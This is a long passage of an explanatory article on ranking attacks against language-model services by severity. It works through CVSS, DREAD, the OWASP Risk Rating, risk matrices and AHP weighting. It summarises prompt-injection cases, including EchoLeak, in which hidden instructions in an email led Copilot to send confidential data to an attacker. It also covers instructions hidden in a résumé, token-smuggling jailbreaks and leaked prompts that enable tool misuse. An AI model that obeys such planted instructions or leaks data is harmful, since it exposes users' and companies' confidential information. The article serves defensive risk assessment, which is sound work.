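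Assuming that the other leaks cost nothing is a simplification, because a small company whose whole product is a clever prompt might lose most of its sales to a copy. OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as secret is sound, but it doesn't help a company that has nothing else to sell. Alibaba and Baidu gave a medium severity rating to the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported to them. That is reasonable for the problem in general, but too high for the cooking assistant and too low for a prompt that contains a customer database password.

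### Leaks that help a second attack

The most harmful result of a leak is often another attack. Yang and colleagues cite two public reports. In one, an attacker could get an email assistant to reveal its system prompt and then bypass its controls, exposing private data. In the other, leaked prompt logic from the coding assistant Windsurf could help an attacker misuse one of its tools to steal configuration files. SecureFlag describes a milder case, in which an attacker hasn't yet stolen anything valuable but learns what to target from the names of an application's tools and the inputs they accept.

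The harm that a leak adds through a second attack is

enabled harm = number of later attempts × (success rate with the leak − success rate without it) × harm per success.

Suppose an assistant's prompt has leaked. Attackers make 100 attempts a year to misuse the assistant's tools, and each success costs $1,000. Without the leak, 2% of attempts would succeed, costing $2,000 in all. With it, 5% succeed, costing $5,000, so the leak enabled $3,000 of harm. The operator also spends $500 rewriting the prompt, which brings the total loss to $5,500. There are two correct ways to divide this loss between the leak and the misuse, and one common mistake.

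| | Filed under the final step | Filed under the cause | Counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt leaking | $500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Tool misuse | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $5,500 | $5,500 | $8,500 |

Tool misuse ranks first if the operator attributes the $3,000 to the final step, and prompt leaking ranks first if they attribute it to the cause. Either method works as long as the operator uses it for every attack in the ranking. The last column is still useful for choosing a defense because it shows the savings from stopping each attack alone. Stopping the leak would save $3,500 and stopping tool misuse would save $5,000, but doing both would save only $5,500 because either defense prevents the same $3,000 loss.

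Filing by cause requires an estimate of how often the second attack would have succeeded without the leak. This is difficult when nearly every application leaks its prompt, because few attackers are left who have not seen it. If 80% of the attempts in the example came from people who had read the prompt, the overall success rate in the operator's log would be 4.4%, which already includes most of the leak's effect. Adding the leak's harm separately would count that effect twice. Unless the operator can tell which attackers had read the prompt, it is safer to file the loss under the final step and note that a leak came first.

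## Turning harm into a severity score

Few operators have good dollar estimates for every kind of harm, so many security teams use a published scoring scheme instead. An analyst answers fixed questions about an attack, and a formula or table turns the answers into a score or a priority. But the schemes count different things as harm, so an attack can rank first under one and last under another.

### How CVSS works

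CVSS, the best-known scheme, is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams. Version 3.1 is an older version, but its equations are simple enough to work through by hand.

The analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

- **Attack vector:** whether the attacker can work over a network or has to get closer, at worst close enough to touch the machine.
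- **Attack complexity:** low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, high if success depends on conditions the attacker does not control.
- **Privileges required:** what access the attacker needs beforehand.
- **User interaction:** whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something.

A fifth metric, scope, records whether the damage spreads to components under separate access controls. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

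Each value has a constant. A high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0, whichever of the three properties suffers. If the scope does not change, the equations are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality loss) × (1 − integrity loss) × (1 − availability loss)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

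If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack.

### Scores for four attacks

Suppose the attacker works over a network, needs no privileges and needs no help from a user. The constants for these answers are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85. For a denial of service with low attack complexity (0.77) and a high loss of availability, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

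exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

The other attacks differ only in complexity and the loss they cause. Data poisoning is rated high complexity (0.44) because the attacker usually cannot control whether a developer collects the altered data.

| Attack | Complexity | Loss | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
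| Denial of service | Low | High, availability | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.5 |
| Data poisoning | High | High, integrity | 3.595 | 2.221 | 5.9 |
| Jailbreaking | Low | Low, integrity | 1.412 | 3.887 | 5.3 |
| Prompt leaking | Low | Low, confidentiality | 1.412 | 3.887 | 5.3 |

On FIRST's verbal scale, denial of service is High (7.0 to 8.9) and the other three are Medium (4.0 to 6.9).

This order follows from what CVSS counts as loss. Denial of service and poisoning have the same impact, and poisoning ranks lower only because it is harder to carry out. If anyone could edit a document that the service retrieves, the attack complexity would be low and poisoning would also score 7.5. Jailbreaking ranks near the bottom because CVSS counts forbidden output as at most a partial loss of integrity.

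The score also does not depend on how long the harm lasts. A flaw that lets an attacker deny all access for as long as the attack continues gets 7.5 whether the attack lasts ten minutes or a week. Financial loss does not count either, so the program in the earlier example that ran up a $43,200 bill over a weekend would score 0 if the service kept answering customers normally.

Several of the answers in the table are debatable, and changing one can change an attack's score a lot. If an attacker needs an ordinary account to attempt a jailbreak, the jailbreak's score drops from 5.3 to 4.3. If the analyst decides instead that the model's safety training makes the attack complex, the score is 3.7. A leaked prompt that contains an administrator's password scores 7.5, because FIRST lists the theft of such a password as an example of a high loss of confidentiality. A leaked prompt that only tells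 a cooking assistant to be friendly arguably causes no loss, so it scores 0. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the answers behind it, as a line of abbreviations called a vector string. Readers should check the vector strings before comparing two scores.

An operator can also adjust the base score to its own needs. The environmental metrics in CVSS multiply each kind of loss by 1.5 if the operator's need for that property is high and by 0.5 if it is low. For example, a legal research service that can tolerate an outage but not a wrong answer has a high need for integrity and a low need for availability. For this service, poisoning scores 7.7, jailbreaking 6.1, denial of service 5.7 and prompt leaking 5.3. Denial of service drops from first to third.

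FIRST's working group set the constants by assigning severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then working with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended level. A CVSS score therefore summarizes expert judgment about ordinary software flaws rather than measured loss, and a 7.5 does not mean 1.4 times as much harm as a 5.3.

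### Flaws and attacks

CVSS rates vulnerabilities, not attacks, and some attacks don't exploit a vulnerability. A flood that fills the network connection doesn't require a software flaw. The 7.5 is actually the score for a flaw that lets an attacker shut the service down, for example by sending a request that crashes the server. Bot attacks are missing from the table for a similar reason. A bot that logs in with a stolen password uses the login page as its designers intended, so there may be no vulnerability to score.

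The score also does not depend on how often attacks occur. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), stresses that CVSS measures severity rather than risk. FIRST excludes the number of customers, monetary losses and threats to life from CVSS, and leaves organizations to consider them separately.

CVSS doesn't measure harm alone either, because the score includes exploitability. Poisoning gets 5.9 instead of 7.5 because it is difficult, and the difficulty presumably also makes successful poisonings rarer. An operator who multiplies the score by frequency would therefore count the difficulty twice. Multiplying frequency by the impact part of the score is safer, and denial of service and poisoning tie on impact.

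### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for the flawed system and for "subsequent systems", meaning anything else the attack affects, which can include human safety. An analyst can therefore record that a jailbroken assistant with access to a factory's controls might injure someone. The ratings are less helpful for a phishing email, because they still don't cover the victim's money and the analyst should count only outcomes that an attacker can confidently achieve.

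The new version also handles unreliable attacks better. Attack complexity now covers only defenses that an attacker has to get around, regardless of the number of tries. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that the attacker does not fully control and that may make repeated tries necessary. This suits a model that refuses a request 99 times and grants it the hundredth. The analyst still has to decide whether safety training counts as a defense that raises attack complexity. It probably does, since its purpose is to stop such requests, but FIRST's examples come from conventional software.

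User interaction has three values instead of two. It is passive when the victim uses the system normally, and active when the victim does something specific and deliberate, such as importing a file. The passive value fits an employee who asks an assistant to summarize her inbox, unaware that one email contains hidden instructions.

FIRST's overview, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, lists a supplemental metric for whether attackers can automate an attack. This metric does not affect the score, so a team that worries about bots would find it useful but has to decide for itself how much it matters. FIRST also asks publishers to label each score with the metrics used to calculate it. "CVSS-B" means base metrics alone, and "CVSS-BTE" adds current threats and the operator's environment. Version 4.0 does not use the equations above, so a ranking should not mix scores from the two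 versions.

### EchoLeak and the range within one attack type

A single severity score for a whole type of attack, such as prompt injection, can mean little. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could read the email and send confidential company data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (Critical).

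The version 3.1 equations give a score of 9.3 if the scope changes, the loss of confidentiality is high, the loss of integrity is low and the attacker needs no help from a user. Other interpretations of the same events are possible.

| Prompt injection | Analyst's answers | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| EchoLeak, scored as above | Scope changes; high confidentiality loss, low integrity loss | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, if the employee's question counts as user interaction | The same, with user interaction required | 8.2 |
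| EchoLeak, if only the leaked data counts | Scope unchanged; high confidentiality loss | 7.5 |
| Instruction hidden in a job applicant's résumé | Scope unchanged; low integrity loss | 5.3 |

The attack method is much the same in every row. The scores differ mainly because Copilot could reach a company's confidential files, while the recruiter's model could only recommend a candidate. An operator estimating the harm from prompt injection should therefore start by listing what its model can read and do.

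A vulnerability can score high without having caused any loss. EchoLeak's 9.3 describes what an attacker could have done, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

### DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC

Three other general schemes often appear in studies of language models, and DREAD is the simplest. The rater scores a threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores. Three of the five criteria concern how easy the attack is, so an easy attack can outrank a more damaging one.

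The OWASP Risk Rating scores likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood is the average of eight factors, including the attacker's skill and motivation and how easy the flaw is to find. Impact has a technical part, covering confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a business part, covering finances, reputation, compliance and privacy. A table then combines likelihood and impact, so that medium likelihood and high impact, for example, give a high risk.

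Because the scheme includes financial damage, it should suit denial of wallet better than CVSS does. However, averaging can produce a low score even when the financial damage is severe. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) average the four business factors and then average the result with the technical part. An attack that bankrupts the operator and does nothing else scores 10 for financial damage and 0 for everything else. Its business impact is 2.5 and its overall impact is 1.25, which counts as Low.

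Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. A software supplier answers questions about whether attackers already exploit a flaw, how useful it is to them, how much control it gives them and whether it endangers the public. A decision tree uses the answers to assign the fix one of four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate". This works well for ordering repairs but is less useful for ranking attacks, because many of them will share the same priority.

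### Fifty-six attacks scored by language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested how well these three schemes and CVSS suit attacks on language models. They chose 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types: prompt injection, evasion (input that causes a wrong classification), model extraction, model inference (finding out what was in the training data), poisoning, white-box jailbreaks (which exploit the model's internals) and black-box jailbreaks (which need only its inputs and outputs).

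Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored every attack under every scheme. The researchers averaged the three scores for each factor and reviewed the systems' reasoning. Many factors hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 attacks had a published proof of concept. DREAD damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9. The researchers concluded that the existing schemes cannot distinguish properly between attacks on language models and that the field needs new ones.

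They measured the variation mostly within each type, though, and low variation within a type is useful for ranking types. If all eight poisoning attacks score about the same, one score can represent them all. The ranking fails when different types have similar scores, or when attacks within a type differ so much that their average describes none of them. The following averages, calculated from the published scores, show some of both problems.

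| Type of attack | DREAD, average | CVSS, average | CVSS, range | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Black-box jailbreaks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.4–8.2 | 8 High |
| White-box jailbreaks | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.9–8.5 | 4 High, 4 Medium |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.3–9.3 | 7 Critical, 1 High |

The CVSS averages differ by at most 0.7 points, while scores for the poisoning attacks alone span four points. The three schemes also produce different rankings. Poisoning ties for first under DREAD, comes second under CVSS and is clearly first under the OWASP Risk Rating.

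#### The metrics or the raters?

Some of the low variation comes from the metrics themselves. Nearly all these attacks arrive over a network, so even a perfect rater would give nearly all of them the same attack vector. A metric with two or three possible values also can't capture small differences. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found somewhat more variation in the OWASP Risk Rating, whose factors are scored up to 10.

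The raters probably reduced the variation further. GPT-4o at first gave two different jailbreaks identical scores, and changed some of them only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Llama gave three other jailbreaks the same scores and cited their similarities as the reason, which may have been correct. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one rater scores two attacks 9 and 5 and another scores them 5 and 9, both attacks average 7, even though neither rater scored them equally.

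To check the method, the researchers had the models score known software flaws that already had official ratings. In the nine comparisons the researchers published, the models reproduced seven of the CVSS ratings exactly but only one of the SSVC ratings. The official scores for these flaws had been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training, which makes the CVSS matches weaker evidence that the method works. No official scores existed for the 56 new attacks, so the models could not have memorized them.

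The published numbers also contain errors. Two white-box jailbreaks have identical CVSS answers but scores of 7.5 and 7.1. The study lists two black-box jailbreaks at 7.2 and one at 5.4, but FIRST's equations give 5.8 and 3.7, respectively. Correcting these three scores would widen the range for black-box jailbreaks to 3.7–8.2, so part of the apparent uniformity comes from arithmetic errors.

The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it has no human scores for the same attacks and no independent measure of each attack's harm. If the attacks are about equally harmful, similar scores are correct. A better test would have several security experts independently score the attacks. If their scores were also similar even though the attacks' known effects differed widely, the problem would lie in the metrics.

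### Fifty attacks scored by people

In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) collected fifty attacks from published research. Security and education experts on their team used DREAD to score each attack for a school or university that uses language models. Zahid and colleagues say that the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones. They do not report how much their own experts disagreed.

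Four attacks were rated critical, each with a score of 9.0: adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection, multi-step jailbreaks and token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words so that a filter misses them. The 11 attacks on infrastructure scored between 6.5 and 8.5, and none was critical. Denial of service and denial of wallet were among the highest of these.

It would be easy to conclude that prompts are more dangerous than outages, but the individual scores suggest otherwise.

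| Criterion | Direct prompt injection | Denial of service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Damage | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 7.5 |
| Exploitability | 10 | 7.5 |
| Affected users | 10 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 10 | 7.5 |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The raters gave denial of service twice the damage score of direct prompt injection, but it ranks lower because it is harder to carry out. Averaging only the scores for damage and affected users reverses the order, with denial of service at 10 and direct prompt injection at 7.5.

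Ransomware shows the same effect more strongly. It scores 10 for both damage and affected users but only 7.0 overall, because the raters assumed the attacker would need great skill. Zahid and colleagues add that criminals can rent ready-made ransomware, and say that raising reproducibility to 10 to reflect this would bring the average to 9.5 and make the attack critical. The average would actually be 8.0, still below critical.

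The result also depends on how finely the study divides each attack. Jailbreaking has four entries and denial of service has one.

| Attack | Entries | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Jailbreaking | 4 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| System prompt leakage | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Jailbreaking ranks first by its worst subtype but third by its average, because its mildest subtype scores only 5.5. Bot attacks have no entry of their own. Prompt leaking ranks last either way, and it also tied for last with jailbreaking in the CVSS example. This agreement is weak evidence, because both sets of scores depend on a few people's assumptions about what a typical prompt contains.

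### Schemes made for AI

Newer schemes try to include what the general ones miss. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) focuses on agents, which are models that can take actions through tools. It starts from a CVSS score and accounts for features of the agent, such as how much it can do without a person's approval, which tools it can use and what it remembers. This addresses the difference between Copilot and the recruiter's model. But because AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, it has the same trouble with attacks that exploit no flaw.

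The framework from 0DIN, an AI bug bounty program that Mozilla started, rates jailbreaks by how many developers' models they work on, how easily an attacker can use them for other forbidden subjects and how good the resulting output is. A jailbreak that works on every major model is more urgent than one that works on a single old model. The framework rates only the method, so it can't be used to compare a jailbreak with an outage.

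In an outcome-based bounty table, a company lists the results of attacks and sets a payment for each, as Barlow recommends for AI flaws. It might pay $100 for embarrassing text, $2,000 for another customer's data and $20,000 for an unauthorized payment. Such a table can cover an outage or a corrupted answer as easily as a jailbreak. But the payments also depend on the company's budget and how much it takes to attract good researchers, so they are not estimates of loss. Bounty programs commonly forbid outsiders from flooding a live service, so the published table may have no row for flooding.

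| Scheme | What it rates | Can it score all five attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Software flaws | No: plain floods and many bot attacks exploit no flaw |
| SSVC | The urgency of fixing a flaw | No, for the same reason |
| AIVSS | Flaws in AI agents | No, for the same reason |
| 0DIN's framework | Jailbreak methods | No: jailbreaking only |
| Outcome-based bounty table | Results of reported flaws | Only if the company adds the missing outcomes |
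| DREAD | Threats of any kind | Yes |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Threats of any kind | Yes |

Only DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating can score all five attacks without being modified, and both depend heavily on the rater's judgment. The OWASP scheme suits an operator that has its own attack counts better, because the operator can replace the guessed likelihood with those counts and keep the impact score. With DREAD, the operator would first have to remove the three criteria that measure how easy an attack is.

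## Weighting the criteria and computing the order

After estimating how often each attack succeeds and how much harm it does, an operator has to combine the two numbers to rank the attacks. If both are in real units, the operator can multiply them to get an expected yearly loss. If they are only ratings, say from 1 to 5, operators usually take a weighted sum or multiply the ratings. An attack can rank first under one method and fourth under another.

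### Expected yearly loss

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × average harm per success

The earlier formula for risk, applied over a year, multiplies the number of incidents per year by the loss per incident. Nobody has to choose a weight, because doubling either number doubles the yearly loss. This is the best of the three methods for an operator with usable estimates in real units.

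Ranking by average annual loss assumes that every dollar lost counts the same. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a measure of risk must also include how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. An operator with $200,000 in reserve may survive outages costing $60,000 a year but not a single $600,000 loss every ten years, although the averages are equal. If the operator counts every dollar beyond its reserve as three, the single loss becomes $200,000 + 3 × $400,000 = $1.4 million, or $140,000 a year, and ranks well ahead of the outages. The factor of three is a choice, so anyone publishing the ranking should state it.

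Expected loss also misleads when the inputs are guesses and the result looks exact. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the loss into four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If each factor could be half or twice its estimated value, the loss could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the estimate to 16 times the estimate. Nine security experts estimated these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, at several levels of AI help for the attacker. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but published them so that experts could see where they disagree,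 which a rating of "high" would not show.

### Weighted sum

Many operators cannot say how often poisoning succeeds, but would agree that it succeeds less often than jailbreaking. Ratings can record that much. With a weight of w on frequency, the score is

score = w × frequency rating + (1 − w) × harm rating.

The ratings in this example are invented.

| Attack | Frequency | Harm | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.2 on frequency, 0.8 on harm |
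|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDoS | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Bot attack | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Data poisoning | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Jailbreaking | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Prompt leaking | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With equal weights, jailbreaking leads and poisoning is fourth. With most of the weight on harm, poisoning leads, although every rating is the same as before. Some algebra shows where the two change places:

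jailbreaking = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w

poisoning = w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 4w

Poisoning scores higher when 5 − 4w is greater than 3 + 2w, that is, when the frequency weight w is below one third. Two people who agree on every rating will therefore disagree about the worst attack if one sets w to 0.3 and the other to 0.4.

In a weighted sum, a point of frequency is worth the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale. This is wrong for very rare attacks. If the frequency scale started at 0, an attack that never happens but would do harm of 5 would score 2.5 with equal weights. It would rank above prompt leaking despite having an expected loss of zero.

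A weight also means little without the length of the scale it applies to. Wall describes a US Army scheme that puts 0.4 on likelihood, rated from 1 to 5, and 0.6 on consequence, rated from 1 to 4. Consequence seems to count for half as much again as likelihood. But going from the bottom to the top of the likelihood scale adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, and doing the same for consequence adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the two count almost equally. (The 75 to 25 weighting in OWASP's 2026 list is another matter, since it divides the score between sources of evidence.)

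#### Deriving weights from the scales

An operator can sometimes calculate the weights instead of choosing them. Suppose each step up the harm scale multiplies the loss per successful attack by ten, from $100 at 1 to $1 million at 5, and each step up the frequency scale doubles the number of successful attacks, from one a year at 1 to 16 a year at 5. Jailbreaking, with a frequency of 5 and a harm of 3, then costs 16 × $10,000 = $160,000 a year, and poisoning, with a frequency of 1 and a harm of 5, costs $1 million a year.

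On scales like these, the ratings are logarithms of the real values, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the values. A weighted sum therefore gives the same order as expected loss, provided each weight is proportional to the logarithm of its scale's step. Here the weight on frequency must be log 2 ÷ (log 2 + log 10) = 0.23, which is below one third, so poisoning leads. If both scales went up tenfold per step, the correct weights would be equal and jailbreaking would lead.

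An article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, warns that adding logarithms with different bases gives nonsense. That is true of an unweighted sum, but the weights above correct for the different bases. The article also objects that tenfold steps are too coarse. Two attacks with identical ratings can differ by a factor of almost ten in both frequency and harm per attack, so one may do nearly 100 times as much total harm as the other.

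### Product of ratings

Multiplying the ratings gives 15 for jailbreaking, 12 for DDoS, 10 for bots, 5 for poisoning and 3 for prompt leaking. This method may be popular because it resembles the expected-loss formula. But such ratings are ordinal, as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. They put things in order, like places in a race, without recording the distance between them. A 4 therefore does not mean twice as much as a 2, and multiplying the ratings has no defined meaning.

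If only the order of the ratings matters, any increasing set of numbers should work as well as 1 to 5. Hillson (2019) describes a set that risk consultants developed by trial and error in the mid-1990s, with 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for probability and 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for impact. The table shows the five attacks scored with this set and with another that keeps 1 to 5 for frequency but uses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for harm.

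| Attack | Product of 1 to 5 ratings | Product with the consultants' numbers | Product with tenfold steps for harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaking | 15 | 0.18 | 500 |
| DDoS | 12 | 0.14 | 400 |
| Bot attack | 10 | 0.09 | 50 |
| Data poisoning | 5 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| Prompt leaking | 3 | 0.025 | 3 |

Poisoning scores half as much as bots in one column, nearly the same in the next, and 200 times as much in the last. The ratings are the same in every column, but the numbers assigned to them differ. Which column is right depends on how much worse a harm rated 5 is than a harm rated 2, and that can't be determined from the ratings alone.

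A product can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a liter of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. The car rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane rates 4 and 1, so the car scores 6 and the plane 4. Yet the plane loses 200 liters a year and the car only 26. (Krisper gives about 100 for the car, which seems to be a slip, but the plane is worse either way.)

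Organizations often put such ratings in a risk matrix, a table with frequency along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. He concluded that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. The example partly fits this pattern, since bot attacks are frequent and mild while poisoning is rare and severe.

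Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to build a matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the strong negative relationship that worried Cox, and risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. Even so, the matrix did not misorder any two infections from different categories. Such errors appeared only after the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them, which seems about right for a first discussion of the five attacks too.

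Weighting frequency and harm does not change the order of the attacks when the score is the product of the two. For example, if an operator multiplies frequency by 0.4 and harm by 0.6 before multiplying them together, every score becomes 0.24 times the original. Wall gives this formula for the Army scheme, although the numbers in the Army's table are weighted sums.

### Asking experts for the weights

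If nobody can derive the weights from real units, someone has to judge them. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks experts to compare criteria two at a time, since people find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to divide 100% among several. Jović, Domazet and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated AHP–Fuzzy AHP Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, chose AHP for judging AI-written teaching material because they did not know the importance of their criteria in advance and could not measure it directly, as is also the case in many severity rankings.

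The expert rates each comparison from 1 (equal importance) to 9, and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. Suppose the expert considers harm 3 times as important as frequency and twice as important as difficulty of repair, and difficulty of repair twice as important as frequency.

| | Harm | Repair | Frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Repair | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Frequency | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
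| Column total | 1.83 | 3.5 | 6 |

Each criterion's weight is the average of its row after every entry is divided by its column total. The weight for harm is (0.545 + 0.571 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.54, the weight for repair is 0.30, and the weight for frequency is 0.16.

The answers do not quite fit together. If harm matters twice as much as repair and repair twice as much as frequency, harm should matter four times as much as frequency, but the expert said three. The consistency ratio measures such mismatches. It is calculated from the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers fit perfectly and is higher when they do not:

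consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1) = (3.009 − 3) ÷ 2 = 0.0046

consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index = 0.0046 ÷ 0.58 = 0.008

The random index is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. Analysts usually accept a ratio below 0.1. If the expert had instead said that frequency was three times as important as harm, the answers would have been circular and the ratio about 0.63. The analyst should then ask the expert to reconsider, because no set of weights represents those answers well.

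To apply the weights, the operator also has to rate difficulty of repair. This example uses invented but plausible ratings of 1 for DDoS, 3 for bots, 5 for poisoning, 4 for jailbreaking and 1 for prompt leaking. The weighted scores are 4.36 for poisoning, 3.62 for jailbreaking, 2.78 for bots, 2.56 for DDoS and 1.32 for prompt leaking.

An estimate of harm often already includes the cost of repair. Adding repair as a separate criterion then counts that cost twice, which favors poisoning in particular. If the operator drops the repair criterion, the expert's 3-to-1 preference gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and poisoning still ranks above jailbreaking, by 4.0 to 3.5.

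When several experts take part, analysts usually combine their answers to each comparison with a geometric mean. If one expert says harm is four times as important as frequency and another says the opposite, the result is √(4 × 1/4) = 1, or equal weights. This average is fair, but it hides the disagreement. Poisoning ranks first with the first expert's weights, last with the second's, and fourth with the average, a rank that neither expert's weights would give it. The operator should compute each expert's order before averaging.

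#### Expert weights for conventional threats

*Modeling Cybersecurity Risk* (2024) ranks malware (malicious software in general), ransomware, phishing and DDoS from the judgments of experts in security, finance and management, who revised their answers anonymously over several rounds. It sets weights with a simpler relative of AHP that compares every criterion only with the first one. This takes less time but leaves no way to check whether the comparisons are consistent. In the resulting ranking, ransomware and DDoS are the greatest threats.

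DDoS's place in the ranking depends on the direction of one scale. The study gives DDoS and phishing the same ratings for severity, financial loss, reputation and recovery. They differ only on ease of detection and prevention, where DDoS gets 3 and phishing gets 2. A higher number on this scale means the attack is easier to detect and prevent, so if every rating adds to the danger score, DDoS ranks above phishing because it is easier to detect and prevent.

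| Threat | Average rating, as published | Average after reversing the two "ease" scales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ransomware | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| DDoS | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phishing | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Malware | 3.0 | 2.6 |

These averages use equal weights and also reverse the recovery scale, since a high rating means an easy recovery. Phishing moves ahead of DDoS, and would do so with any positive weight on detection. Ransomware leads either way, so that part of the conclusion is sounder. An operator should check that a higher number means more danger on every scale before collecting weights.

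#### Language models as the panel

Svoboda and Lande (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, replaced the human panel with GPT-4, which played seven security experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts had to choose a defense for a company's data center against social engineering (attacks that trick employees). They proposed the criteria, made the comparisons and ranked employee training first. The consistency ratio for the main criteria was 0.016. The exercise cost about $4, compared with an estimated $700 for seven people working two hours each.

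Svoboda and Lande did not run a human panel for comparison, so the study supports the saving but not the quality of the answers. It looks odd that the largest weight, 0.264, went to service level agreements, which are contracts that set things like response times, while awareness of social engineering got only 0.120. The low consistency ratio does not show that the answers are right, because it only measures whether they agree with each other. The seven experts were one model playing seven parts, so they probably shared many mistakes. The later journal version, *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025), says that such agents "can emulate expert judgment", which is more than a test without human experts can establish.

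Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with real ones, using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but for quantities they often gave much lower estimates of how far AI would help attackers, and they were more certain than the real experts. A severity ranking depends on the number of attacks and the damage from each, which are both quantities, the kind of estimate the simulated experts handled worst. A simulated panel could reasonably suggest criteria that an operator has overlooked, but people should set the weights.

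### The same attacks on three services

The invented ratings fit a public chatbot that anyone can reach and that has access to little of value. Two other services need different inputs.

The first is an internal assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. Strangers cannot open accounts, so DDoS, bot attacks, jailbreaking and prompt leaking become less frequent. The harm from a bot attack rises from 2 to 4 because a stolen login now gives access to company files. Poisoning becomes more frequent, since many employees can edit the documents and some material comes from outside. Its harm falls only from 5 to 4. Deleting a bad document is much easier than retraining a model, but a document with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential files, which the company cannot take back.

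The second is a public agent that can send emails and make payments. A jailbreak can now cause an action as well as an answer, so its harm rises from 3 to 4. The harm of bot attacks rises from 2 to 3 because a stolen account lets the attacker use the agent's tools. The harm of prompt leaking rises from 1 to 2 because the hidden prompt describes those tools. Poisoning becomes more frequent because the agent reads web pages and emails that anyone can write. The DDoS ratings stay the same.

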